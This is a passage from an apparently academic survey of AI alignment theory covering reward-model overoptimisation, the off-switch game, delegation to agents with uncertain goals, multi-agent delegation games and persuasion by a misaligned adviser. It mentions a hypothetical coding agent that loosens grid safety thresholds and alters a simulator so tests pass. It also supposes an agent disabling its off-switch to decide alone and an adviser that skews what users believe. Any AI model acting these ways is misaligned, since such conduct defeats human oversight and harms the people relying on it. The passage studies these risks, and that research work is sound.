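Applying the formula to the learned reward function with the faulty 12 shows the effect restraint can have. Suppose the base model books the direct flight 50% of the time, the one-stop 49.9% and the overnight 0.1%.

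| Penalty factor $\lambda$ | Chance of the overnight flight | Traveller's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 7.99 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 8.09 |
| 1.2 | 2.0% | 8.53 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 5.44 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 |

Moderate optimisation helps her, because the learned function is correct for the two flights that the base model normally books. She then loses about 3 points when the penalty drops from 1 to 0.5. The learned function and its distance from hers are the same in every row.

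Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for this kind of loss, which depends on the reward error through $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$. They also prove that for bounded rewards, the loss is at most the average size of the error under the base model times a constant that depends on $\lambda$. The principal can derive a cruder limit without knowing the error, because the formula for $\pi$ cannot multiply the chance of any answer by more than $e^{\text{range}/\lambda}$, where the range is the proxy's. With a proxy range of 5 and $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 148, so the chance of an overnight flight could not have risen above 15%. This limit protects her only against answers that the base model rarely gives. Fluri and colleagues showed that a penalty for leaving a reference policy does not in general rule out high regret.

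A simpler form of restraint is best-of-N, which draws $N$ answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model. In the flight example, best-of-N would choose the overnight flight 1% of the time with $N = 10$ and 63% of the time with $N = 1{,}000$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summarisation and on answering harmful prompts safely. At every level of departure from the base model, best-of-N achieved nearly the largest possible gain in reward, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. They measured the gain with the same reward model that the methods optimised, so the results concern efficiency and don't show how much loss an error in the reward model would cause.

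Averaging several reward models is another safeguard. If their errors cancel out on average, the loss from using the mean of $n$ models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the models share. A wrong value for a ticket on hold would be one such error, because every model trained on the same kind of choices would learn it.

Restraint might become more necessary as agents grow more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain about the principal's true rewards before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and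 alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less able agent would do little harm because it would struggle to get a code change accepted.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies at or below what the principal could expect from an agent that knows nothing. Let $v$ be slightly more than she could expect if a capable agent optimised a reward function unrelated to hers. Let $p$ be the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

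$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

bits of information about her rewards. The term in brackets reflects how much it takes to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ arises because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the requirement is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far higher. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about the next. They relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly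 within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the number of groups on the list would still be huge. But they still allow no generalisation between groups. This seems the weakest assumption, since people use learned reward functions because they generalise.

The theorem does not conflict with the STARC guarantee either. If rewards are independent, a proxy that contains information about only a few outcomes is uncorrelated with the true rewards on nearly all the others. Uncorrelated functions are about 1.41 apart, far above the small distances at which the guarantee is useful. The theorem adds an estimate of how much information the principal would need to reduce the distance.

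Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the principal can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some degree of restraint, does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not always equally good in practice. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right degree of restraint. In the flight example, the best penalty factor is about 1.2, and the traveller could find this out only by scoring some of the agent's bookings herself.

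## When to delegate to an AI whose goals are uncertain

The agents in the earlier examples treat their proxy as correct. An agent that is uncertain about the traveller's rewards could ask her before it books. Whether it asks depends on how uncertain it is and how reliable it considers her answer. The traveller is uncertain too, because she seldom knows exactly what her agent's goals are, how accurate it is, or which bookings it can make.

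### An agent that has to learn the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the principal and the agent receive the same reward at every step. The principal's reward function, which only she knows, determines that reward. The agent starts with probabilities for the possible functions and updates them as it watches her act. Both receive more reward when the agent knows more about her function, so she has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn.

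In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$ and she ignores what the robot will learn from her choice, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An observer who assumed she was maximizing the value of her own two items would miss this.

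An agent that is uncertain about the reward function and can learn nothing more about it acts as though the average of all the possible reward functions were the true one. The principal could then measure how far that average is from her own reward function. If the agent can ask her questions, the average no longer determines what it does.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the simplest case of asking. The agent has one action in mind, worth $U$ to the principal. She knows $U$, while the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent can act at once, which bypasses her oversight, or propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the agent off. Both parties receive the same payoff:

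| Agent's move | Principal allows the action | Principal presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant proposes the hotel instead, the user will approve it with probability 0.6, and it is worth 30 on average when she does. Proposing therefore has an expected value of $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. This is 8 more than booking at once, because the user rejects the hotel with probability 0.4 and avoids an average loss of 20 when she does.

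More generally, if the principal always decides correctly, the agent's gain from deferring over its next best move is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The gain from proposing an action rather than deciding alone is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true even if the agent is confident, but the gain can then be tiny. For example, if the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking it is worth 40 and proposing it is worth 40.5.

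An assistant that was certain the hotel was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking. Its average estimate is the same as the first assistant's, so a distance calculated from average rewards would be the same for both, even though only the first assistant waits for permission.

The agent gains from deferring only because the principal's decision depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would give a mixture of $U$ and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the switch is the agent's only source of information about $U$. An agent with another source might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

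### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The car knows what it is supposed to do and would learn almost nothing from the toddler's decision. If an agent is certain about $U$, deferring is optimal only when the principal never errs.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the agent needs only five numbers to make its choice. They are the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the principal decides correctly in each case. Suppose the hotel guest decides correctly with probability $q$ in both cases. For the first hotel, proposing is then worth

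$$0.6 \times 30q - 0.4 \times 20(1-q) = 26q - 8.$$

| Assistant's estimate of the hotel's value | Book at once | Propose, no errors | Propose, 5% errors | Error rate at which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 1.2% |

The same arithmetic applies when the error is the assistant's. Neth considers an assistant that sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes". A confident assistant that occasionally mishears would do better to book without asking, even for a guest who never makes a mistake.

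People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the principal allow an action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. For the second hotel, the assistant asks the guest as long as $\beta$ is below about 6.6. At that value she decides wrongly about 8% of the time, which is more than six times the error rate the assistant would accept if her mistakes were equally likely whatever the stakes.

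If the agent's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{correction}).$$

A correction is a decision that overrides what the agent would otherwise have done. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, which grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how sharply her approval responds to $U$. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to $U$.

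A designer could make the agent defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty reduced the agent's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because it became worse at picking which one to propose.

### Learning her preferences first

In the off-switch game, the agent's beliefs about $U$ are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the agent forms these beliefs. The principal first sends the agent a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. A statistical model turns these into probabilities for her possible utility functions. The agent then considers a new recipe and can adopt it, keep the old one, or defer to her.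 The best choice depends on whether any uncertainty remains and whether she makes mistakes.

| | Principal never errs | Principal sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is certain | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is never best |
| Agent is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if her decision is informative enough |

The tie in the first cell disappears if messages reduce the principal's payoff. An agent that is certain then never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if it expects the gain from asking to exceed that reduction. For the second hotel, the assistant would not ask if a question reduced the guest's payoff by more than 0.5.

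In the cheap-talk model, the agent exaggerates because it wants a different action than the principal does. Here the principal sends the messages, and the agent wants what she wants, so she has no general reason to lie. Benavoli and colleagues find that a misleading message might still help her in a single instance, if she could foresee that a random error would spoil her own later decision.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 principals, each of whom sent 30 comparisons with some errors. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the principal's utility never deferred, as their theorem predicts. Three methods that tracked uncertainty did defer, and made broadly similar decisions. They conclude that developers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty.

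That advice is reasonable, but it protects the principal only if the agent interprets her choices correctly. The agent in the earlier example takes her preference for a ticket on hold to mean that she values the hold for its own sake. More comparisons would make it more certain of the wrong reward function, and it would stop asking while the distance between that function and her true one was still near the maximum.

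Deferring is also harder to analyse when the AI and its principal each know things the other does not. Garber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that letting the two communicate never lowers their shared expected payoff, but that limited communication can make the AI defer less. Presumably an AI that has already heard part of what the principal knows has less to gain from waiting for her decision. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves her.

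### Delegating every problem

All of these games assume that the agent tries to maximise the principal's utility. Economic models of delegation drop this assumption but usually assume that the principal knows the agent's exact bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* covers the case where the principal is uncertain about the agent's goals, accuracy and reach (the options open to it).

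Suppose first that the traveller and the agent have the same goals and options and differ only in their beliefs. The traveller thinks her incoming flight is equally likely to be late or on time. If the flight will be late, the agent gives an 80% probability that it will be late. If it will be on time, the agent gives a 90% probability that it will be on time. On a bet about the flight that wins or loses 1, the traveller expects 0 if she decides alone and 1 if she delegates, because the agent always thinks the true outcome is more likely.

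For delegation to be worthwhile in every possible problem, she must totally trust the agent. This means that if she learns that the agent expects some quantity $X$ to be at least $t$, she must expect the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}(X) \geq t] \geq t \quad\text{for every } X \text{ and } t.$$

Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. To see why it is necessary, suppose that when the agent puts lateness at 90%, the flight is late only 70% of the time. Given a choice between 0.8 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the flight is late, the agent takes the bet. The bet is worth only 0.7 to the traveller, so she should have kept this choice for herself. She may trust an underconfident agent totally, as in the first example, but not an overconfident one.

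If goals can differ as well, the condition becomes stricter. For any two acts $a$ and $b$, if the traveller would prefer $a$ after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer $a$ too. To prove this, suppose there is some combination of beliefs and goals for which she would prefer $a$ but the agent prefers $b$. We can then construct a problem in which the two acts give different results only when the agent has that combination. Delegating this problem can only make her worse off.

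The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and goals, that it could break ties either way, and that the set of acts is rich enough to include such constructed problems. Under these assumptions, delegating every decision requires nearly perfect agreement. This resembles the finding that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable and has the same limitation, because one contrived problem is enough to fail the test.

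A principal who faces only a narrow range of problems can accept a good deal of disagreement with the agent. Suppose she will be offered a bet that costs $x$ if it stays dry and pays $1-x$ if it rains, and she gives rain a probability of 50%. She is certain that the agent gives rain a probability of 60% when it will rain and 40% when it will stay dry. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts exactly the winning bets. Outside that range, it does what she would have done alone. Delegating therefore never makes her worse off, whatever $x$ is, but she still disagrees with the agent about some bets. For example, if she knew that the agent had given 60%, she would be sure of rain and accept a bet with $x = 0.9$, which the agent would refuse.

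### What information is worth and divergence costs

For a known range of yes-or-no problems, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* compares the expected cost of errors. Accepting a gamble that turns out badly is an error, and so is refusing one that would have turned out well. In either case, the cost is the size of the payoff. For a decision rule $D$, with $\mu$ describing how likely each gamble $g$ is, the expected loss is

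$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}(D) = \sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega) \int_{\text{errors of } D \text{ in } \omega} |g_\omega|\, d\mu(g),$$

where $\omega$ is the state of the world, $\pi(\omega)$ is the probability she gives it and $g_\omega$ is what the gamble pays in that state. She should delegate if the agent's loss is no greater than her own. This loss is her regret compared with perfect foresight, so the rule with the lowest loss also has the highest expected payoff.

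The paper's main example is a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal can open it and take what it contains, or leave it and get 0. Alone, she opens it and expects 2.00. The agent first looks into another box, which shows it one of the values that hers does not contain. Its own reward for opening is hers plus either 4 or −3, with equal probability, while leaving the box is worth 0 to both. (Adding the same number to both options would have no effect.)

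| Value the agent sees | Average of the two left | Agent with her goals | Agent shifted by +4 | Agent shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves | Opens | Leaves |
| **Her expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

An informed agent that shared her goals would earn her 2.33, which is 0.33 more than she would get by deciding for herself. The shifted agent earns her 1.92 on average, so the divergence in goals reduces her payoff by 0.42. This loss is larger than the gain from the agent's information, so she should decide for herself. These figures are calculated from the paper's state-by-state table. The paper's printed total for the agent's gains does not match that table, but the conclusion is the same.

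Her loss from divergence rises in steps. She loses nothing from any shift from −1.5 up to just below 1, because the agent still makes the same three decisions as one with her goals. She loses less from the shift of +4 than from the smaller shift of −3, because an agent that always opens the box does what she would have done alone.

She may also be unsure whether the agent is shifted at all. If it shares her goals with probability $r$, and otherwise either shift is equally likely, delegating is worth $2.33r + 1.92(1-r)$. This exceeds 2.00 once $r$ is above 20%, so she should delegate even if the agent most likely has different goals, as long as $r$ is above that threshold. However, people can be badly mistaken about what an AI wants, and the threshold doesn't help someone who misjudges $r$.

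The paper also gives an example with a cautious agent and a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The principal would leave this box, since its average value is −$12.50. With the same kind of peek, an agent with her goals would earn her $29.17 on average, while the cautious agent earns her $22.92. The paper then adds a $50 fee and concludes from its score that she should still delegate. This seems wrong by expected payoff, because the fee is more than twice what the cautious agent earns her. Even if she pays only when the agent opens the box, as in the paper's table, she ends up about $2 worse off on average than by leaving it.

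### An agent with other options

So far the principal and the agent have faced the same problems. An agent with greater reach has options that the principal lacks, and may also face situations that she never would. In the paper's example, the principal can reach three boxes, and the agent can reach those and two better ones. Each box is equally likely to come up. The principal earns an average of 0.67 per box by herself and 1.90 by delegating. The whole difference comes from reach, since both have the same beliefs and goals.

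An agent's access to better options can make delegation worthwhile even when its goals are completely opposed to the user's. Suppose a traveller booking for herself can get a flight worth 5 to her, while a booking agent has access to company fares, and the worst of those flights is worth 6 to her. An agent whose reward function was the exact opposite of hers, at the maximum distance, would pick that worst flight and still leave her better off. Conversely, if airlines quoted higher fares to automated buyers, so that the best flight available to the agent was worth 4, she should turn down even an agent that shared her goals perfectly.

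The distance between goals is therefore never enough on its own to decide whether to delegate. A principal also has to estimate which problems the agent will face. This may be the hardest thing to estimate when the agent is capable, because she knows least about the new options it has.

When a person and the agent face different problems, the paper's score subtracts expected gains from expected losses, and it counts a prize the agent misses as a loss. Suppose the person can reach only a box worth 1. The agent is equally likely to face a box worth 10, which it opens, or a box that contains either 40 or −41, which it sensibly leaves closed. Delegating would earn her 5 on average, but because the missed 40 counts as a loss, the score favors not delegating. Comparing expected payoffs would favor delegating, since 5 is more than 1.

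For small decisions that recur, she could try both arrangements and keep the one that gives better results. In the paper's simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm settled on the right choice as long as payoffs did not vary much. Trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### If the parties are not expected-utility maximisers

These models assume that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs correctly. The delegation paper concedes that this rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, which may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently in different contexts. It argues that the results are still informative, because if universal delegation is difficult between ideal reasoners, it should be harder with opaque systems. That seems right, since an agent with circular preferences must disagree with a consistent principal about at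 least one pair of options.

The off-switch result depends more heavily on the assumption, since maximising expected utility gives the agent a reason to ask. It is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who is certain to update correctly. Neth describes several agents to which this doesn't apply. One gives extra weight to worst cases and may avoid information because it could be misleading. Another works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Designers might want either kind of agent, since many people are cautious in the same ways.

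Neth adds that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse free information in some situation. Such situations may be rare. Asking about the first hotel gains the assistant 8, and a small chance of misusing the answer would leave most of that gain. Asking about the second gains only 0.5, which a small chance of misuse could much more easily cancel.

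The principal may not have a single utility function either. She might be unable to say whether a lower fare makes up for a longer layover. Benavoli and colleagues model this by giving her several utility functions. One option is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good under all of them and strictly better under at least one. If she never errs and the agent is uncertain, no other choice is clearly better than deferring. But the agent may be unable to compare deferring with acting, in which case the model no longer requires it to defer.

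The calculation for the box needs much weaker assumptions. The principal has to know when the agent will open the box, but the agent doesn't have to be maximising anything. For example, no reward function over the three flights describes a booking agent that always takes the first flight on the list, so there is no distance to measure. If the website shuffles the list, the agent's booking is worth 5.67 to the traveller on average, which is still more than the 5 she gets by booking for herself.

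## Games with several principals or several agents

A traveller's booking agent usually competes with others. If a hundred other agents are trying to book the same cheap seats, her result depends on what they do as well as on her own agent's goals. She may also consult several AI systems, each with its own bias. In both situations, she needs to know how the agents' goals relate to each other, which the distance between her reward function and one agent's doesn't measure.

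### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several principals who each delegate fully to their own agent. The agents play a game with one another. A delegation game therefore consists of two games over the same set of joint choices, but only the agents choose. From a joint choice $s$, agent $i$ receives $u^i(s)$ in the agents' game, and its principal receives $\hat{u}^i(s)$ in the principals' game.

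In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, a motorway, and route B, along the beachfront. A car receives a reward of 6 for taking route A and 2 for taking route B. Congestion reduces each car's reward by 3 if both choose A and by 2 if both choose B. The passengers' own preferences differ from these rewards.

| Routes (car 1, car 2) | Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' average | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passengers' average |
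|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Route A gives each car a higher reward whatever the other does, so both take it. Both taking Route A is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The cars get an average reward of 3, but would average 4 if they took different routes.

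The passengers average 2.5 when they could have had 5. Both most prefer the same outcome, with car 1 on the beachfront and car 2 on the motorway, so the loss doesn't come from a conflict between their preferences. Car 1 pursues speed although its passenger would rather see the sea, which is a problem of control, and the cars fail to split up, which is a problem of cooperation. Either kind of problem can come from the agents' goals or their abilities, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures.

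### The four measures

Individual alignment compares an agent with its own principal. It first normalises both utility functions, much as STARC metrics do, by subtracting a constant $c$ and dividing by a norm $m$:

$$u^i_\nu = \frac{u^i - c(u^i)}{m(u^i - c(u^i))}, \qquad \mathrm{IA}^i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(\hat{u}^i_\nu - u^i_\nu).$$

A value of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means exactly opposite ones. If $c$ is the average and $m$ the ordinary Euclidean length, as in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, car 1 has an alignment of 0.24 with its passenger and car 2 has 0.90. (Their own worked example uses the largest difference on any outcome instead, and gets 1/3 and 5/6. That norm is easier to calculate by hand, but it also rates some pairs as maximally misaligned that are not exact opposites.)

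All four outcomes count equally here, including those the cars would never reach. Sourbut and colleagues decided against counting only equilibrium outcomes because the measure would then depend on how capable the agents are.

A passenger added to the original example shows what the number leaves out. She rides in car 1, and the outcomes in the table are worth 0, 2, 6 and 3 to her, against the car's 3, 6, 2 and 0. After subtracting the average of 2.75 from each list, we get a correlation of −1/3. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2 + 2/3} \approx 1.63$, so the individual alignment is about 0.18. When both cars take route A, she gets 0, her worst outcome. A passenger with exactly opposite preferences to the car's would have an alignment of 0, but would get −3 on a scale from −6 to 0, losing only half her range. This less aligned passenger does better because she dislikes a crowded motorway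 less than an empty one.

Collective alignment compares the agents with each other. It measures how far each agent is from an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m^i}{\sum_j m^j}\, m(\mu^w - u^i_\nu), \qquad \mu^w = \frac{\sum_i (u^i - c^i)}{\sum_i m^i}.$$

Here $c^i$ is agent $i$'s constant and $m^i$ is the length of its utility function before the division, so agents with more at stake get more weight. The two cars have a collective alignment of 0.35. They agree on avoiding the crowded beachfront, but each wants the motorway to itself. If collective alignment is 1, all the agents can have their favourite outcome at once. Otherwise the best possible average can be lower than it would be if every agent had its favourite outcome (for the cars, 4 instead of 6). Sourbut and colleagues prove that this shortfall is at most proportional to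 $1 - \mathrm{CA}$.

An agent's individual capability measures how much of the gap between its worst and best attainable utility it secures, given what the others do. With car 2 on route A, car 1 gets a utility of 3 on the better route and 2 on the other. If car 1 picks the better route 70% of the time, it secures 70% of the gap on average, so its capability is 0.7. The definition doesn't depend on why the agent errs.

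Collective capability is the share of the gain from cooperation that the agents achieve. If the cars always take route A together, it is 0. If they split up every time, perhaps by taking turns, it is 1. An average of 3.5 corresponds to 0.5.

### Why perfect individual alignment is not enough

Principals can lose almost everything even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and never makes a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, with two cooperating agents getting 0.99 each, two defectors getting 0.01 each, and a lone defector getting 1 while its partner gets 0. Both agents defect, and each principal gets 0.98 less than if both had cooperated.

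High collective alignment doesn't solve this either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value. It pays both owners the lower claim, but adds a bonus for the owner who claimed less and subtracts a penalty from the one who claimed more. Suppose claims run from €2 to €100 and the bonus and penalty are each €2. The two payments never differ by more than €4, and the collective alignment is above 0.9. But if one owner claims €100, the other can get €101 rather than €100 by claiming €99. Each owner therefore undercuts the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim €2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the share of welfare lost approaches 100%.

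An owner might even prefer a misaligned agent here. If her agent always claimed €100, and the other agent knew this, the other agent would claim €99 and she would receive €97 instead of €2. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing an agent for its effect on rivals. Sourbut and colleagues mention strategic delegation as a related field but do not model how principals respond to one another's agents.

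Even agents that cooperate perfectly may favour the wrong principal. Suppose both passengers have the same preferences as their cars, but passenger 2 is on her way to hospital and everything matters three times as much to her. The cars' average payoff is 4 whichever car gets the motorway, so they have no reason to give it to car 2. The passengers' average payoff is 10 if car 2 gets it and 6 if car 1 does. If car 1's payoffs were 10% larger, the cars would always give car 1 the motorway, which is worse for the passengers on average.

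The problem is that the stake ratio, $r^i = \hat{m}^i/m^i$, is 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. Individual alignment does not measure this difference, because normalisation removes scale. This is harmless with one principal and one agent, but agents that trade off their interests against each other need a common scale. Perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. Reaching the highest average also requires equal stake ratios.

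This assumes we can compare how much different parties have at stake, which is controversial for people and may be meaningless for software. Sourbut and colleagues answer that any outcome that leaves no room for mutual improvement maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The agents' "welfare" can then describe how they settle their trade-offs.

### The bound on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the principals' average falls below the best they could have had. For $n$ principals, and agents that play $\sigma$,

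$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \leq \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1-\mathrm{IA}^i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R(\sigma).$$

The sum over principals is the loss from misaligned agents and gives more weight to principals who have more at stake. The constant $K$ converts the distance between two utility functions into the largest difference on any single outcome. It equals 1 when the distance is Euclidean.

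The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. $w_0$ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average they can reach with their actual individual capabilities, so $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the loss from mistakes. $w_\star$ is their highest possible average, so the other part is the unrealised gain from cooperation. The factor $r^*$, which lies between the smallest and largest stake ratios, converts these losses into the principals' units.

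The remainder

$$R(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r^i - r^*)\big(u^i(\hat{s}_\star) - u^i(\sigma)\big),$$

where $\hat{s}_\star$ is the principals' best outcome, covers unequal stake ratios. It disappears, for a suitable $r^*$, if the ratios are equal or the agents are perfectly aligned with each other.

In the two-car game, the stake ratios are 0.33 and 0.98. (Sourbut and colleagues' appendix has the equivalent figures the wrong way round.) The results below take $r^*$ to be the ratio of the total stakes, 0.65.

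| Part of the bound | Value for the two cars |
|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | 3.0 |
| Mistakes | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 0.65 |
| Remainder | 0.65 |
| **Total** | **4.3** |
| Actual loss | 2.5 |

The passengers' worst outcome is only 3.5 below their best, so the bound gives them no new information. The bound was also looser in Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of larger games. It is mainly useful as a list of what has to go right. A principal who raises individual alignment to 1 removes the largest item in this example, but the other two remain.

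Small mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose the best of three actions. If one of them chooses the middle action, the other can get 0.01 from the best action, 0.0095 from the middle one and 0 from the worst. If both choose the middle action, each gets 95% of the most it could get given the other's choice, but that is only 0.0095 instead of 1. Mistakes can also help. If car 1 wrongly takes the beachfront half the time while car 2 stays on the motorway, the cars' average rises from 3 to 3.5.

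### The chance of conflict in a population

With thousands of agents, nobody could write down every utility function. In 2024, Kierans and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population have conflicting goals, which requires less information. If 70% of agents want the airport to favour early departures and 30% want it to favour late ones, the probability is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$.

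The measure is closely related to collective alignment in this simple case. If the two groups have exactly opposite preferences and everyone has the same amount at stake, collective alignment is $1 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.16$, which is one minus twice the probability of conflict. If the minority has only a tenth as much at stake, collective alignment rises to 0.84, but the probability of conflict stays at 42% because it counts individuals without weighting them by their stakes. Neither measure compares an agent with its own principal, so a population of identical agents would have no conflict even if every one of them ignored what its principal wanted.

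### A single adviser who controls the information

The remaining models have one principal, who makes the final decision but depends on AI advisers for information. In the cheap-talk model, the adviser can say anything, so the principal discounts its advice. Models of Bayesian persuasion assume that the adviser commits to a rule for what it will reveal, and that the principal knows the rule. This assumption fits a deployed AI model with fixed weights, which users can test before they rely on it.

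In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a misaligned adviser of this kind can still help. The state of the world is a string of $n$ bits. The user knows only how likely each string is and wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible. The adviser sees the string and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible.

Suppose a traveller has to guess whether her flight will be late, and the probability that it will be is 30%. If she always guesses "on time", she is right 70% of the time. An adviser that sells delay insurance wants her to guess "late". Its best rule is to warn her whenever the flight will be late and also in three-sevenths of the cases when it won't be. After a warning, the flight is then late exactly half the time, which is just enough for her to guess "late". She receives warnings for 60% of her flights and is right about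 half of those. She is right about all the rest, so she is still right 70% of the time overall. The adviser now gets her to guess "late" for 60% of her flights instead of none, and her guesses are no more accurate than before.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that this holds for any number of bits if they are independent of each other. If they are correlated, the adviser cannot always exaggerate one bit without giving away something about another, and the user may gain. Let $R_0$ be the number of bits she expects to guess correctly without advice. Under any rule that is best for the adviser, the number she expects to get right is at most

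$$R_{\max} \leq \frac{n + R_0}{2}.$$

The advice therefore closes at most half the gap to perfect accuracy. Someone who would get 7 out of 10 bits right alone can reach at most 8.5 with advice. She can always get at least half the bits right by guessing, so her total with advice is at most 3/2 of her total without it.

The proof uses the fact that the two parties' payoffs add up to at most $n$ plus the expected number of 1s in the string, so the more the adviser gets, the less the user can get. The adviser can always guarantee itself a high payoff by drawing a second string at random and telling the user that the true string is one of the two. The user then guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1, because the true string has at least an even chance of having a 1 there. The adviser's best rule must give it at least this payoff, which limits how much the user can get.

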